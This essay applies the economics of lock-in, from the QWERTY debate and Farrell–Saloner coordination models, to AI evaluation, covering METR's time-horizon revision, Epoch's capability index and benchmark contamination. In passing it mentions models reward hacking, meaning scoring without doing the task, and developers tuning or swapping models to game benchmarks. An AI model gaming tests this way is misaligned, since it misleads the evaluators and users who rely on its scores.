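QWERTY's early lead was small. A machine cost $125 in a bad economy, and David estimates that not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon had designs that did not jam in the same way. One of them, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters in its home row that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer it too.

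David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. He identifies three causes of lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A keyboard is useful to an employer only if typists know its layout.
- **Economies of scale.** Each employer who bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY more worthwhile to learn, and each typist who learned it made the machine more worthwhile to buy.
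- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change the keys cheaply. The manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists.

Later layouts also failed to replace QWERTY. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented their layout in 1932, and David reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining typists after no more than ten days of full-time work. He concludes that the market had settled too early on "the wrong system". He also writes that a single story cannot show how common such cases are.

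### The attack on the keyboard evidence

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. Dvorak himself was a naval officer and an expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and he had a financial interest in the keyboard. They also cited a 1956 trial by Earle Strong for the US General Services Administration. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster.

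Strong's trial was small and does not prove that QWERTY is the best layout. But David's claim depends on Dvorak being clearly better, and the two trials had opposite results. The Navy's figure is also a problem for David, because if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a single employer could have profited from it without waiting for anyone else. David answers that a trained typist could leave for another firm, so employers had little reason to pay for training. That is a better explanation for reluctance to fund months of training than for reluctance to fund ten days.

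By 1996, the keyboard story had spread well beyond economics. Reason's *typing errors* (1996) complained that a *Harvard Law Review* article had used it to support a thesis that pure luck decides who wins and loses.

Liebowitz and Margolis also separated three degrees of path dependence, which people often confuse.

| Degree | What happened | An evaluation example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early choices decided the outcome, but it is no worse than the alternative | Evaluators settle on one of two equally good log formats |
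| Second | The outcome is worse, but nobody could have known this at the time | Evaluators choose a test that later models turn out to handle in an unexpected way |
| Third | The outcome is worse, and people could have known and avoided it | Evaluators keep to a weaker test although a better one was available and a joint move would have paid |

Only third-degree path dependence is a mistake that someone could have prevented. Liebowitz and Margolis thought it should be rare, because anyone who sees a better option can profit by organising a move to it. For example, a firm with a better keyboard could rent out machines or pay for training. This argument is weaker for AI evaluation, since the main harnesses are free and nobody earns much by persuading institutes to switch. A government could still pay for a move, but it would have to know which method is better.

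### Later replies

The dispute continued for decades. In 2009 Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl published a defence of David. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, found their paper interesting but thought it failed, mostly because it misread Liebowitz and Margolis. Langlois thinks the issue is whether QWERTY is a case of third-degree path dependence, which requires that people could have avoided the outcome beforehand.

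Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, questioned whether the QWERTY layout was an accident. Kay studied QWERTY and its international variants QZERTY, AZERTY and QWERTZ, and found that each met users' needs and solved the technical problems of its setting very efficiently, which would mean that QWERTY won on merit.

Kay's finding and David's can be reconciled. David agrees that Sholes designed the layout to reduce jams, so it could have been an excellent choice for the machines of the 1870s even if it is a poor one for computers. Arthur thought the most common real cases were of this kind, where people choose a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and the users and equipment that have adapted to it keep it in place. His examples are the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. An AI benchmark could have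 the same history if its designers made it for models that answered in one word and evaluators kept using it on models that reason at length.

### Hossain and Morgan's experiments

Historical cases are hard to settle because nobody can rerun them with a different first mover, but researchers can vary the first mover in a laboratory experiment. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had groups of players choose repeatedly between two platforms, one of which was designed to be better.

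*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), a replication that used the original software, gives the details of the game. Each market had four players, two of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. Players earned more on a platform when more players of the opposite type were on it, and less when the other player of their own type was. In one version, after fees, everyone earned 9 points a round if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. A player alone on either platform earned 1. For the first five rounds only one platform was open, and in many sets it was the worse one. For the next ten, players could choose freely.

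If everyone in this game is on the worse platform, a player who switches alone drops from 7 points to 1, so staying there is stable. Yet players never got stuck on the worse platform in Hossain and Morgan's sixty repetitions, even when it had a substantial head start, according to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). They concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

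Heggedal and Helland got the same result with the original payoffs. In the last of three sets, players chose the better platform at least 93% of the time in every session. The researchers then raised one payoff from 8 points to 19, for a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type but without the rival of their own type. Coordination broke down, and players chose the better platform in the last set only 24% to 51% of the time on average, depending on the session. In theory the change should not have mattered, because this payoff occurs only in situations that at least one player would want to leave.

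These players did not settle on the worse platform either. They changed their choice in 27% of rounds, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland think players were learning from which choices had earned them many points before, so they kept going back for an occasional 19 points. A head start for the worse platform also lowered the chance that a player would choose the better one, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the altered ones, although the first figure is less certain.

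An important similarity between the experiments and AI evaluation is that the groups were small. A developer might also face something like the altered payoff if it can attract attention by leading on a benchmark its rivals don't report. But the players could see exactly what each platform paid, while evaluators often disagree about which method is better. Institutes should also find it easier to coordinate well than the players did, because institutes can talk to each other and the players were forbidden to.

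The larger difference is that players could change platforms every round without losing anything they had built up, so the experiments left out the third of David's causes, the typist's training. They are good evidence that a head start alone rarely locks a small group into a worse option when the better one is obvious. They provide little evidence about a group that has spent years building tests, collecting past results and training staff on one method.

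### Showing that a worse method survived

Supporting the claim that evaluators use Inspect only because the UK institute released it early would first require a rival harness that does the same job better, and a comparison by someone with no stake in either. Dvorak's role in the Navy evidence shows why the comparison should be independent. Evaluation methods are also harder to compare than keyboards. Words per minute is an obvious measure of typing speed, but an evaluation method is itself a measuring instrument, so judging it requires other evidence of what the model can do. A test of hacking ability, for example, could be judged by whether its scores predict success in realistic attacks that neither method includes.

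The comparison would also have to account for how much development each method has had. A widely used harness has had more bug fixes and more benchmarks added to it, so it may be better now because it was popular earlier. Similarly, Arthur thought that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had developed them as much, and that petrol got its decisive advantage from a temporary lead in the 1890s. But people could make this argument for almost any losing method, so it needs specific evidence that the rival would have improved, such as a design that avoids a known fault.

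They would then need to show that the order of adoption mattered. Records of why each institute chose the method would help, as would a group of evaluators who encountered the rival method first and stayed with it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) cites three empirical signs of path dependence: a theoretical reason for the initial state to last, initial conditions that still matter after a very long time, and an equilibrium that arises from features of the design. AI evaluation methods are too new to show the second sign.

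Finally, a method is locked in only if switching would be worthwhile. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* uses the test of whether everyone would be better off in the long run by switching together, even after switching costs. If not, keeping the old method is the right decision, however it first became popular. The method is locked in if everyone would benefit from switching together but each evaluator would lose by switching alone. EleutherAI's original version of MMLU was not locked in, since volunteers rewrote it soon after people noticed the low LLaMA scores.

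## What it costs to change methods, and how converters reduce it

When evaluators change methods, they and the people who read their results lose something, unlike the players in Hossain and Morgan's experiments. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked out when users in this position keep an old standard too long and when they leave it too soon.

### Excess inertia and excess momentum

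Excess inertia occurs when a group keeps an old standard even though its members would gain overall by switching to a new one. Excess momentum occurs when people adopt a new standard even though doing so harms users of the old one more than it benefits the adopters.

Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) found no excess inertia when all users have the same preferences and everyone knows it. Suppose ten institutes decide one after another whether to leave an old method for a new one that each values more. If nine have moved, the tenth will follow, because otherwise it would have no fellow users. The ninth knows this, so it moves once eight have. The same reasoning applies back to the first institute, which moves because it can predict that the rest will follow.

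This no longer holds when institutes don't know each other's preferences. Suppose two institutes share a method, and sharing is worth 2 to each. A new method appears. Apart from the benefit of sharing, its value to each institute relative to the old method, x, is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 2, and each institute knows only its own x. Either institute can switch first, the other can then follow, and switches are permanent.

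An institute will follow if it loses less than 2 by doing so, because staying behind would cost it the 2 from sharing. The chance of this is two in three, so moving first is worth x + 4/3 on average. An institute that waits keeps the 2 from sharing and also gets x if the other moves first. At the point where moving and waiting are equally good,

x + 4/3 = 2 + x(2 − x)/6,

where (2 − x)/6 is the chance that the other institute has a higher figure and so moves first. The solution is about 0.83. If both institutes would gain 0.5 from the new method, both wait for the other and neither gets it.

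Communication solves this case, since both institutes can say they favour the move and then make it. But it can also prevent a worthwhile move. Suppose one institute would gain 0.9 and the other would lose 0.5. Without communication, the first moves and the second follows, for a joint gain of 0.4. If the second says beforehand that it is opposed, the first sees only a one in two chance that it will follow, and would need a gain of at least 1 to take the risk. Farrell and Saloner found that, in general, communication removes inertia among users who agree and can make it worse among users who don't. Members of the Network talk regularly, so they are unlikely to stay with a method that all of them want to leave, but they could still get stuck on one that most of them want to leave.

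*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers transitions that have to be gradual. Suppose the ten institutes change over at a rate of one a year, and each fellow user is worth 1 a year. The first to move has no fellow users in its first year, one in its second, and all nine only in the tenth. Over the decade it loses 45 in comparability (9 + 8 + … + 1) and gains 30 from the better method, so it has a good reason not to go first. The last to move also loses 45, as its fellow users leave one by one, and it gains only 3. Farrell and Saloner call users in this position "stranded".

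Newcomers have no reason to consider how their choice affects institutes that are stuck with an old method. Suppose each fellow user of a method is worth 1 a year to an institute. Four institutes use an old method and cannot afford to change, and six new institutes are choosing between that method and one worth 5 more a year. If all six join the four, each newcomer gets 9 a year from its nine fellow users. If they all adopt the new method, each gets 10, with 5 from fellow users and 5 from the better method. The newcomers gain 6 a year in total, but the four older institutes miss out on 24, because each has six fewer fellow users than it would have had.

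### METR's change of version

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, switched to a new version of its best-known measure in January 2026. The measure, called the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

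METR tests a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 320 minutes and a β of 0.6, for example, a model would have a 73% chance on a one-hour task and a 25% chance on a 32-hour one. The value of h depends on which tasks are in the set and on how long METR thinks each one takes a person.

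In Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or a model could get the score without doing the work. It also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to the UK institute's Inspect.

| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
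| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These models rank in the same order on both versions, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on the old version and 1.5 times on the new one. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old version and 91-fold on the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepted a small change in what it was measuring to get a better set of tasks.

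The uncertainty was large in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5's range was 110 to 1,268 minutes in the old version and 170 to 729 minutes in the new one. For a reader who needed to know whether the model could handle a full day's work, the narrower range was more useful than the new central figure.

The values in the table also contain a mistake that METR fixed on 3 March. Its fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to show where their curves fall. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's (2026) post on its modelling assumptions. Other reasonable choices of curve would cut them by up to 35%.

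The two revisions required very different amounts of work. METR could correct the formula by recalculating from results it already had, but an old model has no results on new tasks until someone runs it on them.

### What evaluators have to redo

Switching costs and network effects both come from a need for compatibility. In Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) framework, a buyer faces switching costs when later purchases have to work with the buyer's own earlier ones, and benefits from network effects when they have to work with other people's. An evaluation method's past results are like the buyer's earlier purchases.

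The most obvious burden of changing methods is having to rerun older models. METR reran only 14 of the 33 models that had values under the old version. Of the other 19, some could not be rerun because they were no longer available, some were too far from the leading edge to affect the trend, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools. METR had tested two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old harness before the models were withdrawn. A single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so evaluating all 33 one at a time would have taken at least 33 to 66 weeks. Running several at once would shorten this.

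People also have to be timed on any new tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Getting three successful attempts at each of the other 26 would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, plus the time spent on failed attempts. The extra attempts matter because human times vary so much. METR found that about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.8.

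When METR switched from Vivaria to Inspect, it had to run models on both harnesses to find out whether the software itself affected the results. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3 had 94 with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons with both, and METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change. METR gave up a harness it controlled for one that many others used, as we would expect from the indirect network effects of shared software.

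The cost of retraining staff is harder to estimate. METR's evaluators have to choose suitable tools for each model, tell the model's own failures from those caused by broken software, and check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Most of this skill probably transfers to a new harness, whereas a QWERTY typist has to relearn finger movements for a new keyboard layout.

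Changing versions also breaks the time series. METR had no new values for models from before 2023, so it joined their old values to the new ones for the full trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because both trends used the same values for the earliest models. For the period since 2023, where METR had values from both versions, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. By comparison, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, though counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

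Finally, somebody has to revise any threshold defined in the old units. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have been below the line at 138 minutes and above it at 214, without any change to the model. The company would have to decide whether it had meant three hours on the old version or the level of danger it once associated with three hours. People who fear tighter rules and people who want them could each find a reason to prefer one reading. If the threshold is set in law, a legislature may also have to approve the revision.

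### When moving together is worth it

Suppose ten institutes use the same method, and each gains 1 unit a year from every other institute that uses it. A new method would be worth 3 units more a year to each institute, with a one-time switching cost of 4 units each. An institute that switches alone would lose 9 units a year and gain only 3, so none does.

| Institutes moving together | Yearly value to each (9 before the move) | Time to recover the cost of 4 |
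|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | never |
| 7 | 9 | never |
| 8 | 10 | 4 years |
| 9 | 11 | 2 years |
| 10 | 12 | 16 months |

If all ten institutes move, each gains 3 a year and recovers its 4 after 16 months. Each comes out ahead by 2 if the new method lasts two years, but loses 1 if it lasts only one, in which case the group was right to stay where it was. A critic therefore needs to know how long the better method will last before describing the institutes as locked in to an inferior one.

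A partial move can also work if the others follow. Once eight have moved, each of the remaining two gets only 1 a year from the old method and could get 11 by joining the eight. Each would then recover its switching cost in under five months.

No version of METR's time-horizon measure has lasted 16 months. The first came out in March 2025 and the second ten months later. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already called the expanded task set "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more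 open-ended ones.

In the example, a version that lasts ten months returns 2.5 to each institute, so it is worth adopting only if changing costs less than that. METR may still have been right to update, since a measure that can no longer distinguish the best models is of little use to anyone. But when versions are replaced this often, costs that recur with each one matter more than costs that carry over. METR can keep using Inspect through several sets of tasks, which spreads the cost of moving to it over all of them. Human completion times for a task, however, are useful only while that task is in the set.

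METR's case is also easier than that of the ten institutes, because METR produces all the values itself. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying the chart closely and AI companies trying to outdo each other's scores, but METR did not need their agreement to revise it. The revision is good evidence of the burden of changing methods, but it provides little evidence of how ten independent bodies would coordinate a change.

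### Gateways between methods

A converter is a tool or scale that lets people read results from one method in terms of another. Paul David, who wrote the account of QWERTY, and Julie Ann Bunn studied the idea in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988), mainly through the early competition between direct and alternating current. The rotary converter, a machine from the late 1880s, let alternating-current power stations supply neighbourhoods wired for direct current. Cities could change how they generated power without first replacing every motor and cable, and alternating current gradually took over.

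In the example of ten institutes, suppose a converter preserves 80% of the comparability between the old method and the new one. An institute that moves alone loses 1.8 a year instead of 9. It still gains 3 a year from the better method, so it is ahead by 1.2 a year and recovers its switching cost of 4 after 40 months. Moving alone can be worthwhile only if the converter preserves more than two-thirds of the comparability, because the annual loss must be less than the annual gain of 3.

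The same converter makes finishing the move less urgent. Once nine institutes have switched, the tenth gets nothing from the old method if there is no converter, and it would recover the cost of joining them in four months. With a converter, it still gets 7.2 a year from the old method, and recovering the cost takes ten months. So a converter should make more institutes willing to start a change, but some of them slower to complete it.

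METR's time horizon is a kind of converter. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single set of tasks is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models, so METR combined three sets and ordered every task by how long it takes a person. But difficulty for AI models doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for models and found hardly any difference between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

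### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places models on a common scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, because its scores rise over a wider range of capability.

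Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 2, and both have a slope of 2. Model P took only the easier one and scored 73%, which implies a capability of 1.5. Model Q took only the harder one and scored 50%, which implies a capability of 2. Q is the stronger model despite its lower score, and the formula predicts that P would have scored 27% on the harder benchmark.

Estimating the difficulties requires models that were tested on both benchmarks. If several models score 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, the second must be harder, and the formula gives the difference in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit these scores, usually in a few seconds. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set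 both using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing each model with one number is a strong assumption. Their formula works fairly well on average, explaining 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Another analysis of essentially the same data found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

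The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that nearly every model fails, because scores close to zero give little information about exactly how hard a test is. Many of the scores that Epoch collected from elsewhere come from different setups. The formula treats a difference in harness as a difference in the model, so the index has the same problem that made MMLU scores hard to compare.

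Ho and colleagues also converted a model's capability, C, into METR's time horizon in minutes, using the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). For GPT-5 this gives about 181 minutes. METR's own figure was 138 on the version available when they fitted the formula, and 214 on the one it released a month later. An error of 0.1 in C, about a tenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

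### Shared records of results

Another kind of converter changes the format of test records without changing the scores. Batzner and colleagues' database, for example, puts results from 31 reporting formats into a common one. This takes 31 translators, while translating directly between every pair of formats in both directions would take 930.

Good records let people change the analysis without repeating the test. Fithian fitted a different kind of curve to results on METR's 228 tasks, and ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons without running any models. Both could do this because METR publishes its data and analysis code. But this works only if somebody thought to record the data that the new analysis needs. ErnestScribbler suspected that METR's harder tasks had gone to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data to check.

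A common format also can't make two tests equivalent. If one evaluator gives a model one attempt at each question and another gives it five, a shared format shows the difference, as long as both record the number of attempts. Estimating what the model would have scored with five attempts on the first test still requires either a statistical model of how attempts affect scores or another run.

### Whether a common scale creates a new lock-in

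Converters reduce lock-in most when users need only a rough comparison. A researcher tracking general progress with a capability index can replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one and keep a continuous series, as long as the benchmarks in the index have enough models in common. The index is much less useful to an institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a high score could mostly reflect mathematics and coding. The institute would need a converter between two biology tests, and few models may have been tested on both.

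The need for overlap also gives popular benchmarks an advantage. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, so developers who want their models on the scale have a reason to run the tests others run. If two groups of evaluators had no models in common, nobody could place their results on one scale. Somebody has to pay to run the same models on both methods, and the benefit goes mostly to others, as it does when someone searches for errors in a common benchmark.

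People are already building on Epoch's index. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the study's finding that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the study and thought that Anthropic had already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's safety policy. If Epoch changed how it weights benchmarks, someone would have to check whether the rate of progress had still doubled.

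Others use the index to extend METR's chart to models METR has not tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI to argue that these extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it may not hold there. But the criticism applies to any chain of converters. Here, an index built from benchmark scores predicts a horizon on METR's well-defined tasks, and readers then treat that horizon as a forecast of messy work that neither measure covers.

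The index would be easy to replace. Ho and colleagues published their code, and a rival index with different assumptions could start from the same scores. An analyst could switch alone, because the change would take little one-off work and preserve most of the comparability. Switching would be harder for a company or regulator whose policy relied on a specific index value. Epoch could make it easier by keeping each old edition available and publishing the old and new values side by side, as METR did for the 14 models it tested again.

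## Why widely used benchmarks wear out

Developers still compare their models mostly on individual benchmarks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* in 2024 that many benchmarks are of low quality, but that people find it hard to switch away from a widely used one "simply because people want to see comparisons of a new model with previous models".

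A developer who picks a new benchmark has to rerun earlier models on it or publish a score with nothing to compare it to. If this is why developers keep using a benchmark, we would expect them to keep using it even after they learn that it is poor.

In 2024, widely used AI benchmarks seemed to be locked in. MMLU was about three years old when Google's chief executive announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0% on it, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon replied with about 82% for Llama. Another popular benchmark, HellaSwag, dated from 2019. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told The Markup that "it's sort of like we kind of just made these benchmarks up". By late 2026, though, three prominent benchmarks had lost their standing within 18 months of their launch, which strong lock-in should have prevented.

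### How concentrated benchmarks are

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, many of which never came into wide use. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks, add that new benchmarks struggle to gain users because the well-cited ones are so dominant. A benchmark can also become a standard by accident, when its makers publish it alongside a model that becomes popular.

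This fits Narayanan's claim, but it would also happen if most benchmarks were not very good. Ott and colleagues found that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation, the point where the best models score so high that the test barely distinguishes them. Users will soon leave a benchmark that saturates quickly, however much they value comparisons.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, measured who makes the influential benchmarks. They started with a public registry of 248 benchmarks for language models, as it stood in June 2025, and gave each one an "authority" score:

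authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars).

A star on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is roughly a bookmark. Cebrian and colleagues then divided each benchmark's authority equally among the institutions whose researchers wrote it. Of 424 institutions, the top three held about 31%, 9% and 8% of the authority, or about 49% together. By comparison, the most prolific model developer had made about 17% of the models in a similar dataset.

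The paper's other figures are inconsistent with this. It gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for authority, on a scale from 0 (all institutions have equal shares) to 1 (one institution has everything). A chart of benchmarks by country has almost the same figure, 0.889, while the table that tests how robust the authority measure is starts from 0.675. As another check, the paper reports a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every institution's squared share, of 0.042. But an institution with 31% would add 0.096 to the index by itself. At 0.042, no institution could have more than about 20%, and no three together could have more than about 35%. Authority is probably concentrated, but the 49% is doubtful.

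The data have limits too. Cebrian and colleagues used a language model to infer each author's employer, and "unknown" ranks seventh among the most connected institutions. The registry is also biased towards well-documented projects in English.

Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of lock-in. Because authority is calculated with logarithms, two benchmarks with 100 citations and 100 stars each have more combined authority than one with 1,000 of both. An institution can therefore rank highly by making many modest benchmarks, even if evaluators can switch freely between them. Citation counts also only grow, so a benchmark keeps its authority after everyone has abandoned it. Cebrian and colleagues compared their top benchmarks with those on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Two of them, MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, were on the original leaderboard, but none were on the updated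 version.

### A simulation of how one benchmark comes to dominate

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how evaluators choose benchmarks. One evaluator arrives at each step. With probability γ, it publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise it picks an existing one, and the chance that it picks benchmark i is

P(i) = A(i)^α · e^(−β·O(i)) / Σ A(j)^α · e^(−β·O(j)).

A is the benchmark's authority and O is its "over-fit debt". Both rise by 1 each time an evaluator picks the benchmark, but O also falls slowly while evaluators use others. The exponent α is 1.5, so popular benchmarks attract more than their share of new users, and β sets how strongly evaluators avoid over-used benchmarks.

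Suppose one benchmark has an authority of 100 and its only rival has 10. If evaluators don't mind over-use (β = 0), the next evaluator picks the leader with a probability of 97%, although the leader has 91% of the total authority. An early lead can therefore reinforce itself, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

The researchers ran 10,000 steps for many combinations of β, from 0 to 0.05, and γ, from one new benchmark in a million steps to one in 500. With almost no new benchmarks, a single one took over, however strongly evaluators avoided over-used tests. Once γ reached about one in 10,000, the HHI, now calculated for benchmarks, dropped sharply to below 0.2. Changing the penalty for over-use made little difference. This suggests that funding new benchmarks would do more to prevent dominance than discouraging people from using old ones.

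However, it is unclear how the rule produces these results. At a rate of one in 10,000 steps, a run of 10,000 steps adds about one new benchmark. An HHI below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks in use, so most of them must have existed from the start, but the paper doesn't give the starting number. If each run started with one benchmark, adding a second could lower the HHI only to 0.5. If none were added, every evaluator would have to pick the original, so the penalty would have no effect.

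If several benchmarks existed from the start, the penalty should matter a good deal. In the example above, a debt of 80 and a β of 0.05 would cut the leader's chance of being picked from 97% to 37%. The code is public, so someone could test this by varying the initial number of benchmarks. Either way, a penalty for over-use works only if evaluators have another benchmark to move to.

In practice, new benchmarks probably appear much more often than once every 10,000 evaluations. If so, the simulation predicts that no single benchmark will dominate, which agrees with the wide spread of results in Batzner and colleagues' database. But the simulation assumes that an over-used test recovers if it goes unused for a while, which is not true of a test whose answers are already in a model's training data.

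### How use destroys a test

The most direct damage comes from contamination, which happens when a model trains on a test's questions or answers. Eriksson and colleagues recount a clear example that Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor found in 2023. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that Codeforces, a programming competition site, had published before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems published after that date. The model had probably memorised the older ones.

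Popularity makes contamination more likely. People post solutions, discuss hard questions and copy the test into other datasets, and developers then collect this material as training text. OpenAI gave this reason for the contamination of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Tessl, a software company, quotes OpenAI as writing that the test and its source code are "broadly used and discussed", which makes contamination hard for developers to avoid.

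Developers can also tune a model to a test without using its questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, the coding benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. A model trained this way improves more on that kind of task than on programming in general. Meta went further with Llama 4, according to its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Developers are more tempted to do such things when more people look at the score.

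Saturation is different because it can happen to a test that few people use. If models get better at mathematics in general, their scores will rise even on a mathematics test that nobody has leaked or tuned for. The test then wears out because it is too easy for the new models, and a less popular test of the same difficulty would wear out just as soon.

### Keeping the questions secret

An evaluator can slow contamination by keeping some questions private. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with six developers, a regulator, several kinds of funder and 51 groups of users. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. Each month the developers decided what to invest in, partly to raise their scores. The study measured the gap between a model's published score on each benchmark and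 how well the model served users whose needs matched that benchmark.

Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The private questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities. The public clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, tested mostly knowledge, but the private version gave more weight to reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at.

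Suppose a model scores 50% on knowledge and 70% on reasoning. A test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would give it 57%. If the private version weights them equally, the model gets 60% without being any more useful to a doctor.

The pattern disappeared when the private questions tested the same mix as the public ones, so secrecy itself did no harm in the simulation. But Dave and colleagues set the differences in the mix by hand, and they offer the results as hypotheses for others to check on real leaderboards.

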